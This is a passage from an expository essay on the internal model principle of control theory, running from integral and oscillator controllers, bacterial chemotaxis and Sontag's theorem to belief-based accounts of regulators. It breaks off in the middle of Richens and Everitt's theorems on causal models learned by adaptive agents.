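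Control theorists treat targets and disturbances as the output of an imagined system called an *exosystem*. Each exosystem represents a whole class of signals. For example, the exosystem for a constant is a single number *w* with d*w*/d*t* = 0, which covers every constant because the equation leaves the value of *w* open.

Francis and Wonham proved the principle in two papers, *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). They dealt with *linear* systems, in which the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Suppose that a controller meets two conditions:

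- The error tends to zero in the long run, whichever signal the exosystem generates.
- This remains true after any sufficiently small change in the plant.

The controller must then feed back the error, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. A controller that regulates several variables needs a copy for each, which is why Francis and Wonham write of a "suitably reduplicated model". A controller needs no copy for disturbances that die away on their own.

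### Cancelling a constant

Take a heated room whose temperature *y*, measured from the temperature outside, follows

d*y*/d*t* = −*a* *y* + *b* *u*.

The controller chooses the heater's setting, *u*. The number *a* measures how quickly the room loses heat, and *b* measures how strongly the heater warms it. Engineers write this plant as *b*/(*s* + *a*). Let *a* = *b* = 1 and the target be a constant temperature of 1, so the error is *e* = 1 − *y*.

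A *proportional* controller makes the heating a fixed multiple of the error, for example *u* = 9*e*. Once the temperature has settled, d*y*/d*t* is zero, so *a* *y* = 9*b*(1 − *y*), which gives

*e* = *a* / (*a* + 9*b*).

The room therefore stays 0.10 below its target. If the heater loses half its power, so that *b* is 0.5, the error rises to about 0.18. A multiple of 99 instead of 9 would reduce these errors to about 0.01 and 0.02, but no multiple removes them, because the room needs constant heat and this controller supplies heat only while there is an error. James Watt's governor for steam engines has the same defect. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), engineers understood by the 1930s that feedback alone can shrink the final error only through high gain, meaning a very strong reaction to small errors. High gain also amplifies measurement errors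 and can make a loop with delays unstable.

An *integral* controller adds up the error over time and bases its action on the total:

d*z*/d*t* = *e*, *u* = *k* *z*.

If the system settles, *z* stops changing, so d*z*/d*t* is zero and the error must be zero too. This argument does not depend on *a* or *b*. If *k* is 1, the total *z* settles at 1, which is the heating the room needs. If the heater then loses half its power, the room cools, the error becomes positive, and *z* grows until it reaches 2 and the room is back at its target.

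The system does have to settle. This simple room will settle for any positive *a*, *b* and *k*, but many plants respond more slowly and can overshoot repeatedly. A course handout from Purdue University describes an unstable loop whose error oscillates and roughly doubles in size every seven units of time.

Most industrial controllers combine a proportional term and an integral term, often with a third that responds to how fast the error changes. Only the integral term removes a constant error completely. John Doyle, a mathematician at Caltech, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof of this is "an old theorem in control theory".

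An integrator contains a model in the sense that, when the error is zero, its equation becomes d*z*/d*t* = 0, which is the exosystem's equation for a constant. With no input, the integrator keeps its current value.

Once a room reaches its target temperature, any controller whose only input is the error receives zero input. The room still needs heat, so the controller must produce a constant output by itself. The right constant depends on the target, the insulation and the heater, so a controller that works for every combination of these must be able to hold any constant.

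### Cancelling a sine wave

Now suppose that a disturbance *d* = sin *t* adds to the heating and takes away from it in turn, while the controller tries to hold the temperature at zero:

d*y*/d*t* = −*a* *y* + *b*(*u* + *d*).

To keep the temperature exactly at zero, the controller must produce *u* = −sin *t*. An integrator can't do this with no error coming in, because it can only hold a constant. An oscillator can:

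d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₂, d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *e*, *u* = *x*₂.

When the error is zero, these are the equations of a frictionless weight on a spring. Once moving, *x*₂ traces a sine wave forever at the disturbance's frequency. The equations fix only the frequency. Any remaining error adjusts the wave's size and timing until it cancels the disturbance. For the room above, the long-run error is zero for any positive *a* and *b*.

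The table shows how far the temperature still swings either side of zero in the long run, with *a* = *b* = 1.

| Controller | Remaining swing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Integral, *k* = 1 | 1.00 |
| Proportional, *u* = 9*e* | 0.10 |
| Oscillator, frequency 10% too high | 0.17 |
| Oscillator, frequency 1% too high | 0.02 |
| Oscillator, correct frequency | 0 |

The integrator is worse than no controller because its corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle after the error. An oscillator at slightly the wrong frequency leaves a small error. A controller would need both an integrator and an oscillator to hold a constant target against this disturbance.

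### Why the plant must be allowed to change

A controller can achieve zero error without an internal model. Someone who knows that *a* and *b* are both 1 can calculate that the room needs a heater setting of 1 and fix the heater there, without a thermometer. The temperature will settle exactly on target. But if the heater then loses half its power, the error will be 0.5, far worse than with proportional control. Adding the proportional controller to the fixed setting gives zero error at first, but an error of 0.09 after the loss of power.

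An even simpler case is a system that disturbances cannot affect. Its output is always right, and nothing inside it needs to resemble the disturbances. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, uses this case to show that any theorem of this kind needs some condition besides perfect regulation. Francis and Wonham's condition is robustness to changes in the plant.

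A controller needs feedback to be robust. After the heater weakens, the room needs a setting of 2 instead of 1, and a controller with no information about the error would keep the old setting. A controller that uses feedback in turn needs a model, by the argument about a controller with no input. Wonham proves versions of these two steps separately for systems described only by sets and functions. Baltieri and colleagues later reinterpreted this abstract framework in terms of beliefs.

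The guarantee survives changes in the plant but not in the controller. Suppose the integrator leaks, so that d*z*/d*t* = *e* − 0.1*z*. With *k* equal to 1, *z* settles at ten times the error, so the controller does no better in the long run than a proportional controller with *u* = 10*e*, and an error of 0.09 remains. The controller can therefore be designed from a model of the room that is inaccurate, within limits, but it must reproduce the kind of disturbance exactly.

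### What the controller models

The mixing tank's feedforward controller measured the disturbance and contained a small model of the plant. The integral controller instead contains the equation that all constant disturbances satisfy, and it neither measures the disturbance nor has an equation for the room. The designer may still need to know something about the room to make sure that the loop is stable.

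The integrator also does not record what has happened in the room. Suppose *z* has risen from 1 to 2. The heater may have lost half its power, or a constant draught may be removing as much heat as a setting of 1 supplies. The stored number and the controller's response are the same in both cases, so the number shows how much heating the room needs but not why.

The model that the internal model principle requires is much more limited than the world models of Richens and colleagues, which cover what every action would lead to. Wonham concedes that the principle, as he states it, represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and problem-solving open. But it does require the controller to have an internal state that can change by the same rule as the disturbance. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem doesn't require this, since a constant regulator that ignores the weather passed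 their test.

### Bacteria that integrate

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of a nutrient rises, it tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays at the new level, the tumbling rate returns to its old value over the next few minutes. Biologists call this *perfect adaptation* if the return is exact. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) explains that perfect adaptation keeps the cell sensitive to changes over a wide range of concentrations.

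Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had proposed a model of the chemistry, and experiments with Uri Alon and Michael Surette showed that adaptation remains precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically. A lecturer at MIT OpenCourseWare calls this "robustness of a robustness" because the tumbling rate resists changes in the nutrient, and that resistance survives changes in the cell. Francis and Wonham placed the same condition on a controller. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains an integral controller, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form.

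A simplified version of the chemistry makes the integrator easy to find. The cell's receptors switch between two chemical forms, only one of which can be active and so affect tumbling. One enzyme converts receptors into this form at a constant rate *c*. Another converts only active receptors back, at a rate proportional to the total activity *A*. If *B* is the number of receptors in the form that can be active, then

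d*B*/d*t* = *c* − *m* *A*,

where *m* measures the strength of the second enzyme. When *B* stops changing, the activity must equal *c*/*m*, whatever the concentration of the nutrient. *B* is therefore the integrator. In the cell, the record takes the form of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors, as *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes. A change in the amount of either enzyme would shift the resting activity, but the cell would still return exactly to the new value.

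An integrator cancels only constant inputs, and this limitation helps a bacterium. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* (2010) simulated cells in a nutrient whose concentration rises exponentially with distance. The cells drift towards the richer end at a constant average speed, and their response doesn't fade because the input keeps rising. A cell that also adapted perfectly to steady increases would lose the signal that guides it to food.

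The equation for *B* assumes that the second enzyme works equally fast on active receptors with and without nutrient attached. In *An approximate internal model principle* (2008), Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias let the two speeds differ slightly. The activity then returns only approximately to its resting value, with an error of the same order as the difference in speed. They also proved, under conditions like those of Sontag's theorem below, that a system that adapts approximately must contain an approximate model of its input. This matters in biology because perfect adaptation in the strict sense "may be extremely rare", according to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023).

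Bioengineers have also built integral controllers into living bacteria. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, describe a design with two kinds of molecule that destroy each other one for one. The cell makes the first kind at a constant rate, which sets the target, and the second at a rate equal to the output. Since equal numbers of each kind are destroyed, the difference between their numbers is the integral of the error and changes only when the output is off target.

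### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's proof assumes a linear system that already comes divided into plant and controller. Few biological systems are even roughly linear, and nobody can say which parts of a bacterium are the plant. Sontag proved a theorem that needs neither assumption, and doesn't require robustness either. In its place is a condition of *signal detection*, which excludes systems that never react to their inputs. The theorem covers systems in which the input enters the equations in proportion to its size, and its conditions are as follows:

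- The system adapts. For every input in some class, its output tends to the same fixed value, and none of its internal quantities grows without limit.
- The exosystem that generates these inputs keeps returning close to wherever it started. Constants and sine waves qualify, but a steadily growing ramp doesn't.
- The system detects changes. After a sudden change in the input, the output, or its rate of change, or some higher rate of change, must respond at once, and it must be the same one in every state of the system.
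- The equations meet two technical requirements, which hold for every linear system. Sontag admits that they are "quite strong" for nonlinear ones.

One can therefore rewrite the system's variables so that some of them form a subsystem whose only input is the system's output. When the output is at its resting value, this subsystem can generate every input in the class.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the output stays at its resting value while the input continues. All the output's rates of change are then zero. By the detection condition, one of these rates has the form *p* + *q* *u*, where *u* is the input, *p* and *q* depend on the system's internal state, and *q* is never zero. If this expression is always zero, then

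*u* = −*p*/*q*

at every moment. Anyone who knew the internal state could therefore calculate the input. Exact cancellation means that something inside the system balances the input continuously, so its changes must mirror the input's.

Bin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a kind of circuit that is common in cells. In its simplest form, with every constant set to 1, an input *u* acts on two substances, *x* and *y*:

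d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*, d*y*/d*t* = *u*/*x* − *y*.

If the input doubles from 1 to 2, production of *y* doubles immediately. But *x* then gradually rises from 1 to 2 as well, and production of *y* falls back to where it was. The circuit adapts perfectly, although *y* has no effect on *x* and a diagram of the circuit would show no feedback between them. Now define *z* = *y* − ln *x*. A line of algebra gives

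d*z*/d*t* = 1 − *y*.

So *z* integrates the error, as the theorem predicts. But *z* is a combination of two concentrations, so no separate part of the circuit integrates the error, and a biologist looking in the cell for a molecule that stores the integral might not find one. "Contains an internal model" therefore means here that a suitable description of the system includes one.

### Nonlinear plants and looser goals

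Nonlinearity also changes what an engineer's controller must reproduce. Suppose a plant follows d*y*/d*t* = −*y*³ + *u*, and the target is *y* = sin *t*. To stay exactly on target, the controller must produce

*u* = cos *t* + sin³ *t* = cos *t* + ¾ sin *t* − ¼ sin 3*t*.

The target has one frequency, but the action needed to track it also contains a component at three times that frequency, which comes from the plant's cubic term, so a copy of the exosystem isn't enough. Bin and colleagues explain that a nonlinear controller needs a model of the action that keeps the error at zero, and that action depends on the plant as well as the exosystem.

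A different nonlinearity would require different extra frequencies. If the plant can change in arbitrary ways, no finite set of oscillators is likely to cover every frequency needed. Bin and two co-authors proved that no controller with finitely many variables is robust to such general changes in nonlinear plants. They consider it unrealistic to demand zero error in these conditions, and recommend approximate designs or controllers with infinitely many variables.

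Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) take this criticism further in *Regulation without calibration*. Exact regulation needs an exact model, so someone must set the model's parameters to their true values. An integrator has no parameters to set, but it is hard to see how an animal could set them for a complex and variable environment. A controller could adjust its parameters as it runs, but in engineers' experience this makes it less robust.

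Sepulchre and colleagues propose regulating events instead of the whole course of a signal. In one simulation, a neuron receives unwanted input from another neuron, which makes it fire when it shouldn't. Cancelling the effect on the neuron's voltage at every instant would require an exact copy of the connection between them. But preventing the extra firing requires only enough inhibition at about the right time, and a badly matched copy of the connection did this across a range of parameter errors. They concede that no general theory of event regulation exists yet. Still, the example shows how much of the internal model principle depends on the demand for exactness. The principle doesn't apply to a thermostat that only has to keep the temperature within a permitted range, which is a similarly loose goal.

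### Internal models in the brain

Neuroscientists use "internal model" for two things. The first is a model of the body, which uses a copy of the command to the muscles to predict what a movement will feel or look like. Most of the experimental work is about these models, which help an animal cope with the delay in its senses. They are models of the plant, however, and the internal model principle does not cover them. The second is a model of how things in the environment move, which corresponds to a copy of the exosystem. In *On the Use of Regulator Theory in Neuroscience with Implications for Robotics*, Broucke surveys attempts to apply the principle to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement.

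Tracking experiments are the closest parallel to the oscillator. Bin and colleagues report that people can follow a target by hand without delay when it moves in a sine wave at up to two cycles a second. Monkeys' eyes follow a target moving in a circle with a lag of only 2 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 milliseconds when the target jumps unpredictably. Visual reaction alone could not produce such short lags. Bin and colleagues conclude that the principle "proves" that a nervous system contains a copy of the exosystem if it can track such movements predictively.

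"Proves" is too strong for these data. The principle assumes that the error vanishes over time, even when the plant changes, but a lag of a few milliseconds is a small error that never vanishes. The approximate version by Andrews and colleagues fits better, but someone would still have to show that a brain meets its technical conditions. Even then, the model could be spread over many variables, as in the circuit with two substances. Bin and colleagues themselves list as an open question how far the nervous system represents internal models explicitly.

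Recordings from neurons can address this question more directly. In one study that Bin and colleagues describe, cats reached for a target that moved at constant speed and briefly disappeared for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Some cells in the cerebellum changed their firing rate when the target began to move and maintained the change while it was out of sight. Their activity didn't appear to reflect limb or eye movements, so the cells may have been encoding the target's predicted motion.

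## When can any regulator be described as modelling its surroundings?

A version of the internal model principle that covers every kind of regulator cannot use the equations that Francis, Wonham and Sontag relied on. Wonham (1976) proved a version for systems described only by a set of states and a rule for moving between them, in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*. Hepburn and Wonham (1984) then treated smooth nonlinear systems in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*.

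In 2025 the same four researchers wrote two papers on the subject. In one, Baltieri and colleagues restated the abstract principle to show which assumption supports which conclusion. In the other, Virgo and colleagues dropped most of the assumptions and changed the meaning of "model".

### The abstract principle

For Baltieri and colleagues a model is a structure-preserving map that reaches every state of the model, like the map from a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour clock. If *μ* is the map, then for every state *x* of the original,

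*μ*(next state of *x*) = next state of *μ*(*x*).

The definition also covers systems with inputs, provided that every input to the model corresponds to an input to the original. So only a system without inputs can model another system without inputs.

A small heating problem shows how the principle works. Suppose the weather alternates between mild and cold, an hour of each. Low heat suits a mild hour and high heat suits a cold one, and the room is then comfortable an hour later. High heat in a mild hour leaves the room hot, and low heat in a cold hour leaves it chilly. The controller checks the room each hour and chooses the next hour's setting. If the room is comfortable, it switches to the other setting. If the room is hot, it chooses low, and if the room is chilly, it chooses high. (A hot room means that the previous hour was mild, so the next will be mild too.) Here is what happens if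 the controller starts on the wrong setting:

| Hour | Weather | Room | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | comfortable | high |
| 2 | cold | hot | low |
| 3 | mild | chilly | low |
| 4 | cold | comfortable | high |
| 5 | mild | comfortable | low |

From the fourth hour on, the room is always comfortable and the heater keeps time with the weather.

The abstract principle makes four assumptions, and this controller satisfies all of them:

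1. The whole system consists of an environment, a plant and a controller. The environment runs by itself, the plant responds to both of the others, and the controller responds to the plant, whose state it can fully observe.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of states in which the plant is on target, and it never leaves that set.
3. Within that set, the controller runs without input, so its next state depends only on its present state.
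4. Within that set, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the *whole* system, including the controller itself. The map that shows this takes each state of the whole system to the state of its controller. While the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Letting the whole system run for an hour and then looking at the controller therefore gives the same answer as looking at the controller first and working out its state an hour later.

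Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the *environment* requires the fourth assumption. If the weather determines the state of the whole system, it also determines the state of the controller. In the example, mild weather maps to low and cold weather maps to high, and the controller alternates in step with the weather.

The proof is short because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, a forum post that explains Wonham's 1976 proof, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author replied "That sounds about right", and added that Wonham's real claim is that the assumptions hold for actual controllers that do their job.

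### Where the assumptions fail

The third assumption comes from error feedback, in which the controller receives no input once the error is zero. But Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers don't work this way. If there is noise and the target is a range, as with a thermostat in a draughty room, the controller has to react to the noise to keep the plant within the range.

Baltieri and colleagues call the fourth assumption strong and "hard to motivate in practice". A small change to the heating controller shows why. Suppose it also records whether it has completed an odd or an even number of low–high cycles. The room is just as comfortable as before, so good regulation gives no reason to rule out this record. But mild weather now occurs with two states of the controller, "low, odd" and "low, even". The weather no longer determines the controller's state, so the required map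 doesn't exist and the controller no longer counts as a model of the weather under this definition.

Without the fourth assumption, the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a room always settles at a comfortable temperature by itself, and we call a clock in the corner the controller. The first three assumptions hold, so the clock is a model of the whole system, but only because it is part of that system. Baltieri and colleagues call a model *trivial* in cases like this, where the system splits into the model and a remainder that have no effect on each other. Thobani objects more broadly, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, that such definitions of a model also cover systems that don't use one.

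### Regulation as consistent belief

Virgo and colleagues consider a regulator that may sense only part of its environment and may respond to it indefinitely. In each time step, the regulator, in state *x*, takes an action that depends on *x*. The environment, in state *y*, moves to a new state *y*′ and produces a sensor reading *s*. The regulator then moves to a new state *x*′ that depends on *x* and *s*.

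The *good set*, *G*, contains every acceptable pair of agent state and environment state. For a thermostat, these are the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. Because each pair includes the agent's state, the goal can also concern that state, as when an animal regulates its body temperature.

Whether the agent succeeds may depend on where it starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set*, *R*, as a non-empty collection of pairs that lies inside the good set and that a system never leaves if it starts there. An agent is a *good regulator* if a regulating set exists.

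The *belief map* assigns to each state of the agent a set of environment states that the agent "considers possible":

*ψ*(*x*) = all *y* for which the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.

These beliefs involve no probabilities. They have to change sensibly, however, and the standard is what a reasonable person would conclude. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set *B*, takes an action, and sees the reading *s*. That person can rule out every state in *B* that would not have produced *s*, and can work out where the remaining states lead. Call the result the updated set. A belief map is *consistent* if, for every state *x* and every reading *s*,

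the updated set obtained from *ψ*(*x*) lies inside *ψ*(*x*′).

This set may be smaller than *ψ*(*x*′), because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. Someone who has narrowed the culprit down to two suspects may later remember only that it was one of five, as long as the five include those two.

The theorem holds that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal is always satisfied. The proof mostly translates one description into the other:

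- A system that starts in *R* never leaves it. In other words, if (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, so is (*x*′, *y*′). By the definition of *ψ*, this means that if *y* is in *ψ*(*x*), then *y*′ is in *ψ*(*x*′). The states *y*′ that can arise with reading *s* are exactly the updated set, so this is the consistency condition.
- *R* is not empty exactly when at least one state of the agent has a belief that allows for some state of the environment.
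- *R* lies inside *G* exactly when every environment state that the agent considers possible is acceptable, given the agent's own state.

Each of these steps works in both directions, which proves the equivalence.

### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree each time step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat reads the new temperature after each step. It switches on at 20 °C or below, switches off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise stays as it was. The good set is every whole temperature from 19 to 25 °C, with the thermostat in either state.

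If the heater is on at 25 °C, the room will reach 26 °C, so this pair can't be in a regulating set. Nor can the pair in which the heater is off at 19 °C. All the other pairs are safe, which gives the largest regulating set and the following beliefs:

| State of thermostat | Attributed belief about the room |
|---|---|
| On | between 19 and 24 °C |
| Off | between 20 and 25 °C |

To check one update, suppose the thermostat is on. Before the reading, an observer reasoning from the attributed belief would expect the room to be between 20 and 25 °C after the next step. A reading of 22 °C narrows this to exactly 22 °C. The thermostat stays on but does not store the exact reading, so its attributed belief returns to "between 19 and 24 °C", which is still true. After a reading of 24 °C, it would switch off and the attributed belief would be "between 20 and 25 °C", which is also true.

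The thermostat can't discard all information, because its beliefs must still guarantee success. Suppose the belief were the same set of temperatures in both states. For each temperature it contained, the set would also have to contain the next one up, since the heater might be on. The set would then have no upper limit, so it could not stay below 25 °C. The beliefs therefore have to differ between the two states, and this difference reflects something real about how the thermostat works.

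The same method applies to an animal that regulates only itself. Suppose a lizard's good set contains every pair in which its body is between 30 and 38 °C, whatever its surroundings. A lizard at 37 °C then meets the goal even on a dangerously hot rock. But if it would overheat there before it could move, the regulating set excludes that pair, so the belief attributed to the lizard at 37 °C rules out the hot rock. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself has a model of its environment.

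The theorem covers far more regulators than Conant and Ashby's, including ordinary feedback thermostats, but it applies only when the agent and environment are deterministic and time moves in steps. Virgo and colleagues expect it to be straightforward to extend the theorem to systems with several possible next states, but they don't expect the same of an extension that uses probabilities. Success is also all or nothing. If a thermostat lets the room reach 26 °C once a year from every possible starting state, it isn't a good regulator for this good set.

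### How the two kinds of model are related

Baltieri and colleagues proved that a model in the control-theory sense always gives rise to a belief interpretation. An observer can find the beliefs by reversing the map from environment states to regulator states. For example, a 12-hour clock that shows 3 could correspond to 3 or 15 on a 24-hour clock, so an observer can attribute to it the belief that the hour is 3 or 15. An hour later the attributed belief is 4 or 16, as it should be, since each possible hour has advanced by one.

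These beliefs change with time, but observations have no effect on them. Suppose the 12-hour clock could see that the 24-hour clock showed 15. A person would conclude that it would show 16 an hour later, but the interpretation attributes to the 12-hour clock a less precise model, in which 15 may lead to either 4 or 16. In that model 3 may also lead to either, so learning whether the 24-hour clock showed 3 or 15 doesn't change the prediction. Baltieri and colleagues regard this as a very simple case of belief updating, and they consider belief interpretations the more general notion of a model.

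The beliefs that come from such a map also never overlap, since each hour on the 24-hour clock maps to only one hour on the other. No such map could have produced the thermostat's beliefs, which overlap because a room at 22 °C is compatible with both of the thermostat's states.

Observations have no effect because the abstract principle describes the controller only after it has reached its target. In the heating example, the controller used its observations in the first three hours to correct its timing when the room was hot or chilly. Those corrections are the part of its behaviour that looks most like learning about the weather, but they are not part of the model that the principle shows to exist.

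### The observer's choices

To be this general, the theorem has to let the model depend on an observer as well as on the regulator. Virgo and colleagues list three choices the observer has to make: which part of the world to treat as the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. The last is the choice of a regulating set.

The thermostat has nine possible regulating sets. The smallest contains only the cycle the system eventually settles into, in which the room warms from 20 to 24 °C and cools again. This set gives the belief "between 20 and 23 °C" when the thermostat is on and "between 21 and 24 °C" when it is off. These beliefs are as consistent as the wider ones in the table.

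The observer also chooses the environment that the beliefs are about, which need not be the one the agent is in. If the thermostat would also work in a fish tank, the same theorem lets an observer attribute to it a model of the fish tank, even if it has never been in one. The observer must already know the environment to write down the beliefs, so the theorem, unlike the results on general agents from Richens and colleagues, can't be used to discover an unknown environment by studying the agent.

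The idea of a belief map comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), where the beliefs are probabilities. One example is a machine that counts how often it has received each of two inputs, say heads and tails. An observer might say that the machine is estimating the bias of a coin and at first considered every bias equally likely. After five heads and two tails, it would estimate that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another observer might say that the machine knows the coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and is trying to find out which. The same counts would then give odds of 8 to 1 in favour of two thirds. Both accounts follow Bayes' rule exactly, and nothing inside the machine favours either. The paper leaves open the possibility that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention,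 could.

Whether an interpretation is consistent is a factual question about the machine, so an observer can't choose just any interpretation. Every machine has a trivial one, in which its beliefs never change, but interesting ones are harder to find. For example, a machine with finitely many states might be able to jump from any state to any other after any input. A given prior and an input that it allows for have only one correct posterior. Since the machine could end up in any state, every state must carry that same posterior, so the machine's beliefs can never change.

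The approach develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's test is whether this improves our predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead requires the system's physical behaviour to be consistent with beliefs that update correctly and actions that are optimal given those beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute states that combine beliefs and desires, and also model some agents with limited reasoning ability.

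### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop keeps a door open just by staying where it is. It has only one state and no sensors. It still has a model of its environment according to the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, because it is a good regulator.

The doorstop's belief can even be complicated. Suppose a strong enough gale would push the door shut. The regulating set then contains only the weather states that will never lead to such a gale, and describing them might take a great deal of meteorology. The doorstop "believes" that the weather is in one of these states. It believes the same thing an hour later, which is consistent because weather that will never lead to such a gale still won't an hour later. All the complexity comes from the weather and the observer's description of it. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking such a model seriously.

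Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who gathers evidence and rules out suspects until only one is left. The detective's attributed beliefs change with the evidence and would reflect what the detective really knows. They call the detective *intertwined* with the environment, because success depends on complex feedback between the two. They place many systems between these extremes, including simple robots that rely partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave.

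The thermostat is one of these intermediate cases, since it needs only two different beliefs. The regulator that leaves the boiler on low all year in a well-insulated house is closer to the doorstop. Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer of regulators must start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from their own theorem, because a designer can make a wedge to serve as a doorstop without first building a model.

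### Could one measure how trivial a model is?

Virgo and colleagues don't define intertwinedness, though they suggest numerical measures might show which of an observer's choices are better than others. An obvious candidate is the amount of information the agent's state carries about the environment. The doorstop's state carries none. Once the thermostat has settled into its cycle, knowing whether it is on or off gives an average of 0.25 bits of information about the temperature.

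But an ordinary thermometer on the same wall carries the full 2.25 bits and regulates nothing. A measure of non-triviality must therefore capture whether the agent *uses* the information to succeed.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) considers a chain that runs from a challenge in the environment, through a sensor and the agent's internal state, to the agent's response. If the agent regulates better than chance on a given task, some information must pass through every link. The theorem requires only that the amount be greater than zero, and the amount doesn't determine how the agent uses the information.

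An experiment can help show whether the agent depends on the information. Suppose we disconnect the thermostat from its sensor and feed it a recording of earlier readings, half a cycle out of step. It receives each reading as often as before and runs the heater for just as long. But the heater now goes off when the room is at 20 °C and doesn't come on again until the room has cooled to 16 °C. Disconnecting the thermometer on the wall would have no effect on the room. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* calls for this kind of experimental control, which matches the inputs and doesn't simply damage the agent.

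Even this test would show only that the thermostat depends on its readings, and a simple reflex would pass it too. To distinguish the thermostat from the detective, a measure would also have to reflect how many different beliefs the agent needs to succeed and how much those beliefs depend on evidence gathered over time. It should also give similar results for all nine of the thermostat's regulating sets, or it would partly measure the observer's choice. *The Algorithmic Regulator* instead uses algorithmic information theory to address when a regulator has a model. This theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so it doesn't need probabilities.

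## Must an agent that copes with changed conditions learn what causes what?

An observer using the method of Virgo and colleagues must already know how a room behaves to describe its thermostat's beliefs. By contrast, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent keeps making good decisions however conditions change, an observer can work out from those decisions what causes what in its environment.

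The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether AI needs causal reasoning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without it. But many recent programs adapt to new tasks without any explicit causal model, so simpler methods might be enough.

### Seeing and intervening

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who has to decide whether to give patients a painkiller. The patients may have disease X, disease Y, or both. The doctor can't observe the diseases, but other treatments can cure them. Suppose a third of patients have X. Half of the patients with X also have Y, and a fifth of those without X have Y, so 30% of all patients have Y.

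These figures don't show which disease causes the other. If X makes people prone to Y, curing everyone of X will reduce the share with Y to 20%. If Y makes people prone to X, curing X will leave the share with Y at 30%. (Richens and Everitt assume that the variables include every common cause, so a hidden third factor can't explain the link.)

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A *causal model* adds the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. If the arrow runs from X to Y, the model is

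P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*).

An *intervention* changes a variable from outside. Curing everyone of X, for example, is written do(X = 0). If the arrow runs from X to Y, this removes the factor P(*x*) and leaves P(*y* | *x*) unchanged, so Y becomes as common in everyone as it was in people without X. If the arrow runs from Y to X, the model is P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*), and the intervention removes the second factor, so the probability of Y stays the same.

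Richens and Everitt treat a distribution shift as an intervention. They concentrate on *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. Such a rule might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. These rules make sense whatever the causal graph looks like, whereas a rule such as "give Y to everyone who has X" would create a loop if Y already caused X.

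A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with given probabilities. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. No single local intervention can make the coin fair, but a mixture can, by setting it to heads half the time and tails the other half.

Mixtures of interventions can produce any probabilities for the variables, but some changes in conditions are not interventions. For example, a ward that admits only patients with X selects people without changing anything about them, so half of its patients have Y whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

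### The three theorems

In the theorems, an agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. It also receives a description of the shift, such as "everyone has been cured of X", so the agent is formally a function from interventions to policies.

The task must be what Richens and Everitt call *unmediated*, meaning that the decision does not affect any variable in the environment that matters for the utility. The painkiller example meets this requirement because the drug relieves pain without curing or causing either disease. Also, no single policy can be best in all conditions. This rules out trivial cases that the 1970 theorem allowed, such as the well-insulated house. Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

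Regret, written *δ*, is here the difference in average utility between the best policy and the agent's policy, not a fraction of the best. The theorems are as follows:

1. If the agent is optimal after every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities. This covers every variable that affects the utility, whether directly, through other variables, or by informing the decision.
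2. If the agent's regret is at most *δ* after every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When *δ* is small, the largest possible error in the probabilities grows in proportion to *δ*.
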